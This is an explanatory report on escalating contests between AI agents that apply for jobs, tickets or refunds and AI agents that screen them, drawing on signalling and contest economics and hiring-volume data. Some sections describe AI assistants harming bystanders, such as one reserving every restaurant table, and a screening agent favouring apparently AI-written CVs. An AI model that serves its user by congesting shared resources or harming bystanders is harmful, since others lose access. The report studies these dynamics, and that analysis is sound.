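# Arms races between AI agents that apply and AI agents that screen

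## What applications and queues do, and what agents change

People use AI systems to apply for jobs and university places, grab tickets and restaurant tables, and press companies for refunds. The institutions that receive these requests use AI systems to sort, refuse or answer them. When there are fewer places than people who want them, each side's improvement gives the other a reason to improve. In hiring, journalists and recruiters call this an arms race.

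In the summer of 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard advertised an IT job in its human resources department and received 178 applications, where a year earlier it might have received a couple of dozen. According to The Irish Times' *The signs are AI prefers AI-written CVs* (2026), staff cut the pile to about a dozen, gave a description of the role to an agent built on Microsoft Copilot, and had it score the remaining candidates. Staff also ranked the same people themselves, and the two lists did not match. The agent favoured candidates who claimed exceptional achievements in record time, or big projects despite little experience. Their applications looked to staff as if AI had helped to write them, though nobody confirmed this. Katherine Rathbone, the firm's head of HR, suggested that because AI skill was among the criteria, the agent may have treated signs of AI in a CV as evidence of that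 skill. Humans made the final choice and did not hire the agent's top candidate.

One vacancy at one firm is weak evidence about AI screening in general, but it probably involves both kinds of system this report covers. From here on, an *applicant agent* is an AI system that writes, submits or pursues a request for one person who wants a scarce place or a concession. A *gatekeeper agent* is an AI system that sorts, scores, refuses or answers such requests for the institution that grants them.

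Applicant agents vary considerably in how much they do. The Atlantic's *The Job Market Is Hell* (2025) describes a graduate called Harris who sent 200 applications without success. He read each posting himself, used ChatGPT to help with his résumé and the screening questions, and submitted the applications himself. The reporter in 404 Media's *‘I Applied to 2,843 Roles’* typed one command, and a bot then went through LinkedIn listings, generated a résumé and a cover letter, and applied to 17 jobs in an hour. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, calls the first approach advisory and the second direct.

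It is hard to say how often applicant agents meet gatekeeper agents, because figures on AI use in hiring differ widely. Stoller (2026) writes in *Robots screening robots* that more than half of job candidates and nearly 90 per cent of the companies that screen them use AI, but gives no source for either figure. The Institute of Student Employers surveyed 155 large British graduate employers and found that only 16 per cent used AI in recruitment and another 29 per cent planned to start within a year, according to BBC reporting summarised in *AI use in CVs and interviews challenges recruiters’ efforts to assess candidates* (2026). Differences in country and type of employer may explain part of the gap. The question asked may also matter, since "using AI in hiring" can mean drafting the job advertisement or booking interviews as well as scoring people.

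### What effort did at the gate

Applying used to take work, which limited how many people applied and provided information about who they were.

Someone who needs two hours to tailor an application and has ten hours a week to spare can send five, so they have to choose which five. Recruiters receive fewer applications as a result, and each comes from a person who passed over other openings to write it. If tailoring takes two minutes instead, the same person can send three hundred and no longer has to choose. Recruiters in The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) complain that it is harder to tell who is qualified and who is interested.

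Daniel Chait, who runs the recruiting-software company Greenhouse, proposes to restore the limit on how many applications people send by having a voice AI interview every applicant. He told Fortune (2026) that nobody would send out thousands of automatic applications if each one required an interview. Greenhouse recently bought a company that makes such interviewers, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal. It works only as long as applicants have to do the talking themselves, and they can already use AI to cheat in automated interviews.

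*Friction* is the general word for the time, effort or annoyance that a procedure demands, whether or not anyone intended it. When friction falls for applicants, some of the burden turns up elsewhere as *congestion*, the cost that each extra request imposes on the gatekeeper and on all other applicants. Katie Tanner, an HR consultant in Utah whose case The Star describes, received 400 applications for one remote job within 12 hours and more than 1,200 within days, at which point she took the post down. Three months later she was still whittling down the candidates, some of whom were presumably still waiting for an answer. At the energy company EDF the cost fell on people who had not yet applied: it closed its graduate scheme early after 12,000 applications in three weeks. (That was only 10 per cent more than the year before, and EDF's head of early careers recruitment went no further than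 calling AI a likely contributor.)

No single applicant caused either pile-up, and other people had to do the reading. Shahidi and colleagues call this an externality, a burden that a decision places on people who had no part in it. A customised cover letter may take its sender almost no effort, but the employer still has to process it, and enough such letters make the right candidate harder to find.

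### Spence's signalling model

The second function of effort is to carry information, and the standard theory of this comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Spence asked how an employer who cannot observe ability before hiring might infer it from something applicants choose to acquire. He used education as his example and assumed that it does not raise productivity, so that he could isolate its effect as a signal.

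A weaker worker is worth 1 to the employer and a stronger worker is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the weaker worker 1 and the stronger worker half that. The employer cannot tell them apart, so it pays 2 to anyone with at least B units of education and 1 to everyone else.

- A weaker worker who clears the bar ends up with 2 − B, and without education gets 1. Staying out is better if B is more than 1.
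- A stronger worker who clears the bar ends up with 2 − B/2, and without education gets 1. Clearing it is better if B is less than 2.

So any bar between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly. With B at 1.5, the weaker worker doesn't study, because studying would net only 0.5, while the stronger worker studies and nets 1.25. The employer's belief that educated people are worth 2 turns out to be true, so the employer has no reason to change the bar.

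A *costly signal* is an action that reveals something about its sender only because it costs less to people who have the quality sought. Spence counts time and mental strain as costs along with money, so the model also applies to cover letters. Someone who knows the trade may write a good, specific letter in an hour, while a bluffer needs a day.

Signalling wastes some effort even when it works. If the two groups are equal in size and there is no signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With an education bar of 1.5, the weaker workers get 1 and the stronger ones net 1.25, so both groups are worse off. Raising the bar from 1.1 to 1.9 takes more effort from the stronger workers without sorting people any better. Spence grants that this calculation leaves out the benefit to society of putting the right people in the right jobs. Stronger workers can also gain from signalling when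 they are scarce. If they make up a fifth of the population, everyone would earn 1.2 without a signal, while a stronger worker facing a bar of 1.1 nets 1.45.

In Spence's general version of the model, a signal works only if the bar lies between 1 divided by the weaker worker's cost per unit and 1 divided by the stronger worker's. If a new tool cuts both costs to a tenth, to 0.1 and 0.05, the workable range moves to between 10 and 20. The signal survives if the employer can demand ten times as much of it, and the stronger workers then spend as much in total as they did before. If the tool instead brings both costs down to 0.05, no bar can work, because it would have to be both above and below 20. A signal can therefore survive a proportional fall in costs, but a tool that helps weaker workers more than stronger ones can destroy it. Application letters are vulnerable to both kinds of change,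 because there is a limit to how good a letter can get, and an employer cannot ask for one ten times better. Anaïs Galdin, a Dartmouth researcher who has studied the matter, says in OODA Loop's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable* that firms' ability to pick the best worker "may be worse due to AI".

People can keep putting effort into a signal that no longer carries information. If an employer facing the same half-and-half population pays 1.5 to workers who clear a low bar of 0.4 and 1 to those who don't, the weaker worker nets 1.1 by clearing it and the stronger one 1.3. Both amounts exceed the 1 they would get otherwise, so everybody clears the bar and the employer can't use it to tell them apart. The market doesn't correct this, because anyone who stopped alone would be worse off. The result holds even if clearing the bar takes both groups the same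 effort. Employers could therefore keep asking for cover letters long after the letters have stopped being informative.

The old frictions were not a well-designed filter, though. A ten-page form is easiest for people with free time, a quiet room and a relative who has filled in such forms before. Under Spence's condition, a signal must be easier to send for people who have the trait it signals, so a completed form signals those advantages. It signals fitness for the job only to the extent that those advantages correlate with fitness.

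### Three kinds of gate

Spence says his reasoning also applies to admissions procedures and consumer credit. It does not apply everywhere that people ask for scarce things, and how agents change an application process or queue depends on its purpose.

Hiring and university admissions are *sorting gates*, where places and reviewers' attention are scarce and applicants differ in ways that matter to the outcome. A good result puts people where they fit without too much reading and writing, so the gatekeeper needs true information about each applicant. The employer in Spence's model could hire everyone and adjust the wage, but most real sorting gates have a fixed number of places. This makes them, at least in the short run, a *positional contest*, in which applicants compete on rank and one person's gain is another's loss. In 2025 Goldman Sachs had 360,000 applicants for 2,600 internships, or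 about 138 for each place, according to Money Talks News' *It’s a ‘Paradox’*. If all the applicants had improved their CVs by the same amount, the same 2,600 people would have got the internships.

Concert tickets, restaurant tables and appointments at a public office are allocated through *racing gates*, where the slots are identical or nearly so, the price is fixed or zero, and whoever arrives first gets one. The seller needs to know at most that each buyer is one person, since a limit of four tickets per head means little if one buyer can pose as fifty (a Sybil attack). It doesn't need to judge who deserves a seat. A good outcome is that the slots go to people who will use them, under a rule that the losers accept as fair, without everyone spending money on speed. Getting up early to queue rationed the slots, and perhaps favoured the keenest people and those who had the morning free. An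 agent can watch a booking page all night for a cancellation, which gets its owner a table but doesn't increase the number of tables. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents keep monitoring, and keep trying after repeated failures, at a much lower marginal cost than people.

*Claims gates* handle requests such as a passenger's claim for an airline refund, a subscriber's cancellation, or a patient's appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay. The number of successful claims isn't fixed, and a valid claim stays valid however many other people have one. The scarce resources are the company's staff time and its money, which it would usually rather keep. A good claims gate quickly accepts valid claims and rejects invalid ones, and it gives busy claimants the same answer as persistent ones. Friction does harm here that it doesn't do in a ticket queue, because people with valid claims give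 up. An applicant agent that keeps pursuing a claim despite long waits may therefore correct an injustice, but it may just as well press an invalid claim repeatedly. The contest is mainly between the claimant and the company, and other claimants suffer chiefly from delays when the appeals desk falls behind.

In practice, a process that sorts applicants can also become a race when it comes under pressure. When EDF closed its scheme early, it still sorted the 12,000 people who had applied, but anyone who had planned to apply in the fourth week was shut out for being too late.

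### Whose agent it is

An agent acts for a principal, the person or firm that deploys it. The gatekeeper agent at Addleshaw Goddard clearly acted for the law firm. The principal is less obvious on the applicant's side, where Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. A *bring-your-own* agent belongs to the user, carries the user's instructions and data from site to site, and uses whatever access a site gives the public. A *bowling-shoe* agent comes from the platform where the transaction happens, and is named after the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers.

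The user's own agent can compare rival platforms, keeps more of the user's information private and has no built-in reason to favour the site it is visiting. But platforms may throttle or degrade its access, and it takes money or effort to set up. The platform's agent works immediately, can use data and functions that outsiders can't, and will often perform better on that platform. The platform can also use it, however, to steer users towards options that suit the platform or to leave out what competitors offer, and users find it hard to inspect or take elsewhere. These are forecasts and arguments from economic theory, with little data yet to support them. One of the five economists works for Amazon, which has a stake in which kind of agent wins.

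The platform's agent serves the user as far as the platform's interests allow. The user's own agent serves the user, but its provider's interests may also shape what it does, because very few people build an agent themselves. They rent one from a company that may charge by the prompt or make its money from advertising. A company paid by volume earns more when its customers apply more often, whether or not that helps them.

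Platforms have a reason to care about congestion that individual applicants lack. In January 2025 LinkedIn gave premium subscribers a feature that shows how well their qualifications match a vacancy. LinkedIn says applications to "low match" jobs fell by 10 per cent among subscribers who had it. That probably saved applicants time, and it certainly suited recruiters, who are also LinkedIn's customers. A few months earlier, the company had launched an AI agent for recruiters that conducts screening chats and suggests top applicants, so applicants who rely on LinkedIn's tools are taking advice from a company that also equips recruiters to screen them.

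## Why both sides escalate, and when the contest is zero-sum

An applicant doesn't need to believe that AI improves hiring in order to start using it. It is enough to suspect that rivals will.

### The adoption game

Suppose Ann and Bea, who are equally suitable, apply for one job worth 100 to each of them. If neither or both use an applicant agent, each has an even chance. If only one does, she gets the job 80 per cent of the time. The agent costs 10, including the subscription and the time it takes to set up and check. Each cell shows their average payoffs.

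| | Bea uses no agent | Bea uses an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann uses no agent | Ann 50, Bea 50 | Ann 20, Bea 70 |
| Ann uses an agent | Ann 70, Bea 20 | Ann 40, Bea 40 |

If Bea doesn't use an agent, Ann gets 70 with one and 50 without. If Bea does, Ann gets 40 with one and 20 without. Ann therefore does better with an agent whatever Bea does, and the same is true for Bea. Both use agents and get 40 each, when they would have got 50 each if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Shahidi and colleagues argue more generally that adopting agents can be rational for each person yet leave everyone worse off than they could have been, particularly where one person's agent harms others.

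The result depends on what the agent costs. It gives an advantage worth 30, so neither applicant would use one that cost more than that. If it were free, both would use one and lose nothing. If it saved each of them typing worth 15, they would end up with 55 each, which is more than they would have without agents. Cheap agents therefore create the dilemma only if applicants also spend what they save on competing harder.

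Adopting an agent can also help the other people involved. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied people negotiating with AI help and found that when one person delegated to an agent, the counterparts gained at least as much as that person did. People used the agents too little because they disliked giving up control. Negotiators can reach a deal that leaves both sides better off, but Ann and Bea have nothing to trade.

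### How much effort rivals put in

The standard model of how hard people compete is the Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. In its simplest form, n identical rivals compete for one prize worth V. Each chooses an amount of effort, x, at a cost of c per unit, and wins with a probability equal to their share of everyone's effort, X. A rival's expected net gain is

V·x/X − c·x.

An extra unit of effort raises the first term by V(X − x)/X² and costs c, so a rival stops where the two are equal. Because the rivals are identical, X is n times x. Substituting that gives

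x = (n − 1)V/(n²c).

Multiplying each contestant's effort by the unit cost c and the number of contestants n gives total spending of (n − 1)V/n, which does not depend on c. When effort gets cheaper, everyone buys proportionally more of it and spends the same as before.

When ten rivals compete for a prize of 100 and each unit of effort costs 1, each rival puts in 9 units and together they spend 90. If agents cut the unit cost to 0.1, each rival puts in 90 units and together they still spend 90. Economists call this loss *rent dissipation*, because the contestants' spending uses up the value of the prize. Each rival spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance of 100, so it nets 1 on average. If they all agreed to make the same tiny effort, each would net almost 10.

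*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a formula for contests between unequal rivals that can be used to trace the escalation one adopter at a time. Here an agent cuts its user's unit cost from 1 to 0.1, while everyone else's stays at 1.

| Rivals with an agent | Net gain of each rival with one | Net gain of each rival without | Total effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
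| 0 | – | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.01 | 99 | 19 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 800 | 80 |
| 10 | 1 | – | 900 | 90 |

The first adopter wins about 90 per cent of the time and total spending collapses, so at this stage agents seem to bring only savings. When a second rival adopts, the two compete so hard that applying at the old cost is no longer worthwhile, and the other eight drop out. Each of the eight can return by adopting an agent, but doing so leaves less for the rest. Once all ten have agents, each nets 1 again, but the employer has ten times as much application material to deal with.

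The exact cancellation depends on the assumptions that costs rise linearly with effort, the prize is fixed, and effort does nothing for the employer. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, rivals waste less. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives a formula under which quadratic costs would halve the loss, from 90 to 45. The size of the prize doesn't affect the wasted share when costs are linear, but in a different contest with quadratic costs, described in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), a bigger prize increases the share wasted.

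How sharply the gate rewards a small lead also matters. In a more general Tullock contest, each rival's effort is raised to some power before the shares are worked out, and a higher power makes a small lead count for more. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), two rivals put in effort worth the whole prize once that power reaches 2. With ten rivals, this happens at about 1.11, and even the net gain of 1 disappears. A gatekeeper agent that ranks applications more consistently than a tired recruiter could push a contest in this direction if it ranks them on polish.

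Frankel and Kartik study contests in which rivals differ and their effort reveals the difference, as in Spence's model. The losses can be just as large as in Tullock's model, where rivals are identical and the employer therefore learns nothing from their effort. With one prize, evenly spread ability and signalling costs that fall in proportion to ability, the wasted share is again (n − 1)/n. If everyone's costs fall by the same proportion, that share doesn't change, much as in Spence's model. It rises with more rivals, fewer prizes or a smaller cost advantage for abler people.

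All of this assumes that more effort always produces a better application. Suppose a letter stops improving after 20 units. At the old cost, each of the ten rivals stopped at 9, so the ceiling made no difference. With agents, each would go to 90 without the ceiling but stops at 20. Each spends 2 and nets 8, and total spending falls from 90 to 20. Applicants are better off, but the employer now has ten equally good letters, which no longer show any differences in ability. Applicants who want an edge have to look for it outside the letter.

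### How many applications they send

Job seekers can escalate by sending more applications. If 100 seekers compete for 10 vacancies and each sends 3 applications, employers receive 300, or 30 per vacancy. If each sends 10, employers receive 1,000, or 100 per vacancy. Employers hire ten people in both cases, so a seeker's chance of getting a job stays at about one in ten. At five minutes per application, employers' total reading time rises from 25 hours to 83.

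A seeker can't easily keep sending few applications when everybody else sends many. If employers pick at random, someone who sends 10 applications when everybody else sends 3 has about a 28 per cent chance of at least one offer. The chance falls to about 3 per cent for someone who sends 3 when everybody else sends 10. Each seeker is better off sending more whatever the others do, just as Ann was better off using an agent.

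Employers also lose information, because someone who applies to all ten jobs no longer has to choose among them. Shahidi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to online actions in general. People may sensibly ask their agents to apply, message or post in bulk, but these actions were valuable partly as signals.

### How gatekeepers reply, and whether the loop settles

Suppose each employer has time to read 30 applications properly and now gets 100. It could skim them all, or read the first 30 to arrive, which would make applicants race to apply first. It would probably do better to have a gatekeeper agent score all 100 and then read the top 30, provided the scores correlate with suitability.

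Applicants now have to get into the screening agent's top 30, which makes it worth paying for an applicant agent that writes with the scorer in mind. Since 70 of every 100 applications never reach a human reader, it also makes sense to apply to even more employers. Automatic screening is reasonable for each employer, but it gives applicants a reason to send more applications, which makes employers more dependent on automatic scoring.

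Employers can also stop relying on the material that agents produce. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found a pattern consistent with employers shifting from cover letters to work histories, which partly made up for the lost information. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, reach a similar conclusion in theory. They study *manipulation ability*, meaning how easily an applicant can improve application materials without being better suited to the place. When this ability varies more among applicants with similar records, the best hiring rule comes closer to judging the record alone. Judging the record alone removes the reason to polish application materials, but it is hard on people who don't have much of a record yet.

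In the simple models, escalation eventually stops. A Tullock contest has one equilibrium for each set of costs, and effort stays there until the costs change. The number of applications stops growing when everyone has applied everywhere, or when another application costs more than its shrinking chance of success is worth. But at equilibrium the ten rivals together spend 90 to compete for a prize worth 100, and a cheaper or better agent restarts the escalation.

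Real agents may not settle so neatly. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) draws on research into the El Farol problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if it isn't crowded. If they all reason the same way, they all make the same choice, and the bar is either packed or empty. That research found that variety among the participants keeps attendance near capacity, and that individual sophistication matters less. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that more intelligent agents can do worse as a group when they face a similar choice about a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many rivals they have. These experiments used small groups of agents, but the worry carries over to hiring. If thousands of applicant agents run on the same few models and all notice the same vacancy with few applicants, they will crowd it with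 applications.

### When the contest is zero-sum

When the number of jobs is fixed, competition for them is zero-sum, but the total benefit can still change. The resources spent writing and reading applications reduce it, and better matches between people and jobs increase it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, suggests that truly zero-sum settings are fairly rare.

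The volume example gives a rough idea of how much better the matches would have to be. Going from 3 to 10 applications per seeker means 700 extra applications, or 70 for each hire. At five minutes each and £24 an hour for the reader's time, reading them costs £140 per hire. A recruit who is 1 per cent more productive in a £28,000 job would probably cover that within a year. Reading time alone is therefore a weak argument against applicant agents, at least for jobs that last. Congestion does more damage if it leads employers to pick worse people, because a recruit who is 1 per cent less productive costs more than all the extra reading.

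The overall benefit of agents depends largely on whether they make matches better or worse. They can improve matches most where different jobs suit different people. An agent that reads a thousand advertisements and finds the three that fit its user improves the match without adding many applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), which found that employers could no longer learn much from written applications on one platform, suggests that workers could instead use language models to signal which kinds of jobs they want. If everyone wants the same jobs and employers all want the same people, agents have much less room to improve matches and mostly change who gets the jobs.

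Finding a good match this way requires the agent to know its user well. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Annie Liang in which AI clones search an unlimited pool of other people's clones for the best partner. Small errors in how a clone represents its owner matter more as the number of relevant traits grows. With enough traits, people do better by meeting just two others in person. Hadfield and Koh also ask, but do not answer, whether congestion could eliminate the gains from easier search even when only a few traits matter.

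Agents can also help people who used to be put off by the effort of applying. If someone who would have given up on a ten-page form now gets the job, another applicant doesn't, but the employer gains if the newcomer is the better fit. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to lead people to try things they otherwise wouldn't, and they cite research in which algorithmic help with writing raised job seekers' hiring rates. That result doesn't show that employers hired more people overall, because some of those jobs may have come at the expense of applicants without help.

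Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, models a similar trade-off for AI-generated content. More AI use keeps raising welfare when congestion is low, but when congestion is high, welfare rises at first and then falls. The model doesn't show which side of the peak a particular job market is on, but it suggests that early benefits are poor evidence about what happens once everybody has an agent.

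Spence's comparison of markets with and without signals left out the benefit of putting the right people in the right jobs. Frankel and Kartik include a benefit of this kind, in a market where firms invest more in workers they believe to be abler. Signalling then beats treating every worker as average only if ability varies enough. In one version, where signalling uses up half of what workers gain from being recognised, the standard deviation of ability has to be larger than its average, which is a very wide spread. If most applicants could do a job about equally well, an elaborate contest is probably a waste for everyone involved.

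Racing gates come closest to pure waste, because there is little to gain from matching particular applicants to particular places. One exception is an agent that books a cancelled table that would otherwise stay empty. People with valid claims against a company aren't competing with each other in this way.

### Why faithful agents can still produce bad results

An agent can contribute to this escalation without malfunctioning or putting its provider's interests first. AI safety researchers often use *alignment* to mean that an AI system acts on the values and preferences of its principal. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own user won't prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

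Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This serves one user well, but if every diner's assistant does it, no restaurant has a table left, even though most of the bookings will be cancelled. Everyone would prefer that each person book only one table. But an assistant that held back on its own would only reduce its user's options, since other assistants would take the tables it left. Reservations worked before because hardly anyone would phone forty restaurants. Hammond and colleagues think that many other social processes also depend on limits to how much people can do.

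*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when users can choose how selfish their assistants are. Three language models wrote strategies for three standard games, under either selfish or public-spirited instructions. In one game, each player can keep 1 unit or contribute it to a pot, which doubles and is shared equally among all players. A contributor gets back half of the contribution in a group of 4, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64.

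The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users whose assistants had earned more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did badly. The assistants followed their instructions, and the users chose sensibly given what they could see. The games are much simpler than a job market, and Willis and colleagues say they are describing where such pressures lead, not predicting how fast a real population would get there.

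Bystanders can lose out even when there is no contest. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put an assistant, its user and a bystander into simple grid worlds. Helping the user reduced what the bystander could do in 27 to 96 per cent of those worlds, depending on the assistant's objective and capability.

Users may also make their agents tougher bargainers than they are. Hadfield and Koh point out that it helps to be represented by someone less desperate to reach agreement, and that an AI agent's preferences are easier to choose than a human representative's. If both sides choose stubborn agents, they may lose deals that would have suited them both.

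Telling one agent to show restraint doesn't solve this, because its user bears the disadvantage while rivals get most of the benefit. Restraint becomes worthwhile for the user when a rule, such as a limit on applications or a fee for each one, binds rivals too. Hammond and colleagues suggest that delegation might make such rules easier to apply, because they could target the agents.

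## The growth of mass job applications

When applying gets easier, people should send more applications, and companies that publish hiring figures report a large rise. The most widely quoted figures come from Greenhouse, whose customers received an average of 116 applications per opening in 2022 and 244 in 2025. Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026) repeats these numbers from Inc.com. Greenhouse's *Roadmap AMA*, a notice for an online event, confirms that the dataset covers more than 640 million applications to more than 6,000 organisations. Royle's *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (2026) puts the average at about 254 by August 2026.

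LinkedIn says applications on its site rose by more than 45 per cent in a year. The Star reported that figure in June 2025, along with an average of 11,000 applications a minute. Four months later, a LinkedIn representative repeated the 45 per cent figure but gave a rate of nearly 9,500 a minute (Caldwell, 2025, *Recruiters are ‘drinking through a fire hose’ of job applications, experts say*). A lower rate is odd for a site with fast-growing volume, unless the two rates cover different seasons. The 45 per cent figure also counts applications across the whole site, so it would rise if LinkedIn simply gained members or vacancies.

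LinkedIn and Greenhouse both have a commercial interest in overwhelmed recruiters. LinkedIn sells them an AI agent, and Greenhouse (2025) advertises fraud detection and other tools for what it calls a messy and overwhelming flow of candidates. Other recruiting-software companies have the same interest and also report rises in applications. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) draws on 109 million applications handled by Perry's employer, Ashby. HR Dive (2026) reports data from Employ, and Metaview (2026) analyses public records of 128 million applications to 1,612 companies.

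| Source | What it counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Enterprise (Greenhouse data) | Average per opening | 116 (2022) | 244 (2025) |
| HR Dive (Employ data) | Average per opening | 207 (2024) | 258 (2025) |
| Metaview | Average per opening | 60 (2022) | 181 (2026) |
| Metaview | Median per opening | 5 (2022) | 45 (2026) |
| Perry (Ashby data) | Average per hire | 121 (early 2021) | 291 (early 2026) |

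The typical job draws far fewer applications than the average. Half of the jobs in Metaview's file that opened in 2026 had drawn 45 applications or fewer, but a minority with very large numbers of applicants pulled the average up to 181. Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, told Royle that companies with famous brands can get tens of thousands of applications for one opening, while similar but less well-known companies may get very few. According to Fortune (2024), customers of the software company Workday received 173 million applications for 19 million new openings in the first half of 2024, or about nine per opening. But the median in Metaview's file has grown ninefold since 2022, so ordinary jobs are also drawing more applications.

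The 412 per cent rise in applications per recruiter that Greenhouse reports partly reflects cuts in recruiting staff. If that figure covers the same years as the series on applications per opening, each recruiter must also be handling about 2.4 times as many openings as before. Recruiting teams in Greenhouse's European data shrank by 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to Recruiting Headlines' *The Hire Standard*.

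### What automatic application services do

The user of an automatic application service supplies a CV and says what kind of work they want. The software then scans listings, rewrites the CV and cover letter to match each advertisement, fills in the form and submits it. eMarketer's *The AI hiring arms race is pitting bots against recruiters* describes two such services, Sonara and Jobhire, which apply to hundreds of jobs that their users may not be qualified for. LazyApply and aiApply send applications while their users sleep, according to Hindustan Times' *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters*.

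Chait told Fortune that a tool costing about $20 is advertised as applying to every job on Greenhouse, which listed 175,000 at the time. Someone who uses it for 1,000 applications pays 2 cents for each. If a new job is worth $10,000 to that person, an application is worth sending even when the chance of success is one in 500,000. Applicants therefore have little reason to skip any vacancy, which is why some employers now limit applications. OpenAI, for example, accepts five per person in six months.

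### How much of the growth AI caused

Much of the rise came too early for AI to explain it. Codell (2023), in *2023 Trends Report*, analysed 13 million applications, mostly to American technology companies, and found that weekly applications per job roughly tripled between January 2021 and April 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so few applicants can have used it before the last months of that period. Codell attributed the increase to fewer open roles and the 150,000 layoffs at American technology companies in 2022. In a later update, applications per job in January 2024 were about 3.1 times their January 2021 level for business roles and 2.6 times for technical ones. ChatGPT's first full year therefore seems to have added little at these companies, although the January and April figures aren't strictly comparable.

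One-click application buttons make it easy to send many applications, but they existed before 2021, so they can't by themselves explain why the number of applications began to rise sharply then.

A weak job market also raises applications per hire, even if the number of applications stays the same. Hiring among customers of Gem, another recruiting-software company, is 30 per cent below its 2021 level, according to Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*. That fall alone would raise applications per hire by 43 per cent. Among Ashby's customers, applications per hire rose by 140 per cent, so a similar fall in hiring there would explain less than half of the increase.

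Growth in the number of people looking for work doesn't explain the rest. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the United States had 5.5 million unemployed jobseekers in 2018, of whom 55.0 per cent sent out résumés or applications. In 2025 it had 6.4 million, of whom 56.1 per cent did so. The number of unemployed people applying therefore rose by about 20 per cent, from 3.0 million to 3.6 million. If applications have doubled or tripled, most of the growth must come from people sending more each, or from people who already have jobs, whom these figures exclude.

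Greenhouse data reported by Hindustan Times also show an increase, with the average candidate sending 239 per cent more applications than when ChatGPT came out. AI would be expected to have this effect, but people also apply more when employers keep rejecting them. In addition, Greenhouse sees only applications to its own customers, so its count per candidate would rise if more employers signed up.

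Comparing regions helps a little, because people in Europe and America can use much the same tools. Ashby found that applications per hire only doubled in Europe, the Middle East and Africa over five years, with the sharpest rise from 2022 into 2023. Business roles there get 170 applications per hire, against 229 in the Americas. The gap is much wider for technical roles, at 254 against 610. Since the American layoffs that Codell describes were in technology, the wider gap suggests that the job market matters a good deal. American engineers may also have taken up automatic services sooner.

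In-person jobs can attract thousands of applications, even though fewer people can apply for them than for remote jobs. The founder of the startup Paces told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, that he had received 23,000 applications in 30 days for eight in-person jobs in New York.

The most recent figures don't show application volume rising steadily as AI improves. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) reports that applications in the United States stayed flat from January to August 2026 while hires rose by 27.7 per cent, cutting applications per hire from 249 to 199. Among Ashby's customers, applications per hire peaked at 319 in late 2024. In Metaview's data, the average number of applications per job was the same for jobs opened in 2025 and in 2026, but the median rose from 26 to 45. Software applying to obscure vacancies that people used to overlook could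 explain this pattern. However, Metaview warns that the mix of employers changes from year to year and that its data don't show how applications were written.

The weak job market probably started the rise in applications, and AI probably helps sustain and spread it. None of these figures separates applications sent by software from those sent by people, so any estimate of AI's share is a guess.

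### What volume does to a shortlist

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 20 of them are suitable. A screener, human or AI, passes 80 per cent of the suitable applicants and 10 per cent of the others. That puts 16 suitable and 98 unsuitable people on the shortlist, so 14 per cent of the 114 are suitable.

Now suppose 4,000 people apply, but still only 20 are suitable. The same screener passes 16 suitable and 398 unsuitable people, so only about 4 per cent of the 414 on the shortlist are suitable. If the employer interviews ten people picked at random from the shortlist, the chance of meeting at least one suitable person falls from 79 per cent to 33 per cent. To make the shortlist 14 per cent suitable again, the screener would have to pass only about 2.5 per cent of unsuitable applicants instead of 10 per cent.

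The result depends on how many of the extra applicants are suitable. If 80 of the 4,000 were suitable, the shortlist would be four times as long, but 14 per cent of the people on it would still be suitable. The employer could then read a random quarter of the applications without lowering the quality of its shortlist. Services that apply regardless of qualifications reduce the proportion of suitable applicants in the pool.

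Perry's data show that 4.7 per cent of applications for business roles and 3.6 per cent for technical roles now lead to an interview, down from 7 to 8 per cent in 2021. Perry also reports that a larger share of interviewed candidates gets an offer than in 2021, which would suggest that employers still find the right people. But employers now interview 17.6 people for each technical hire, up from about 11.6. Both could be true if candidates were turning down more offers, although Gem reports that its own customers' offer acceptance rate is the highest since 2021. Each technical hire also takes more interview time, at 23.3 hours, up from 18.

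### Whether sending more helps the sender

The best data on this come from before ChatGPT. In 2018 a US government survey asked unemployed people how many jobs they had applied for in the past two months, how many interviews those applications had led to, and whether they had received any job offers since they last worked. Dalton and Groen (2020), in *How do jobseekers search for jobs?*, report the answers:

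| Applications sent | Had at least one interview | Had received an offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 62% | 27% |
| 11 to 20 | 73% | 29% |
| 21 to 80 | 81% | 31% |
| 81 or more | 85% | 20% |

People who sent more applications were more likely to get an interview, but those who sent the most were the least likely to have an offer. Dalton and Groen suggest that people who expect to struggle may apply more to compensate, or that people in a hurry may choose jobs less carefully. Only the second explanation would mean that sending many applications hurts the sender.

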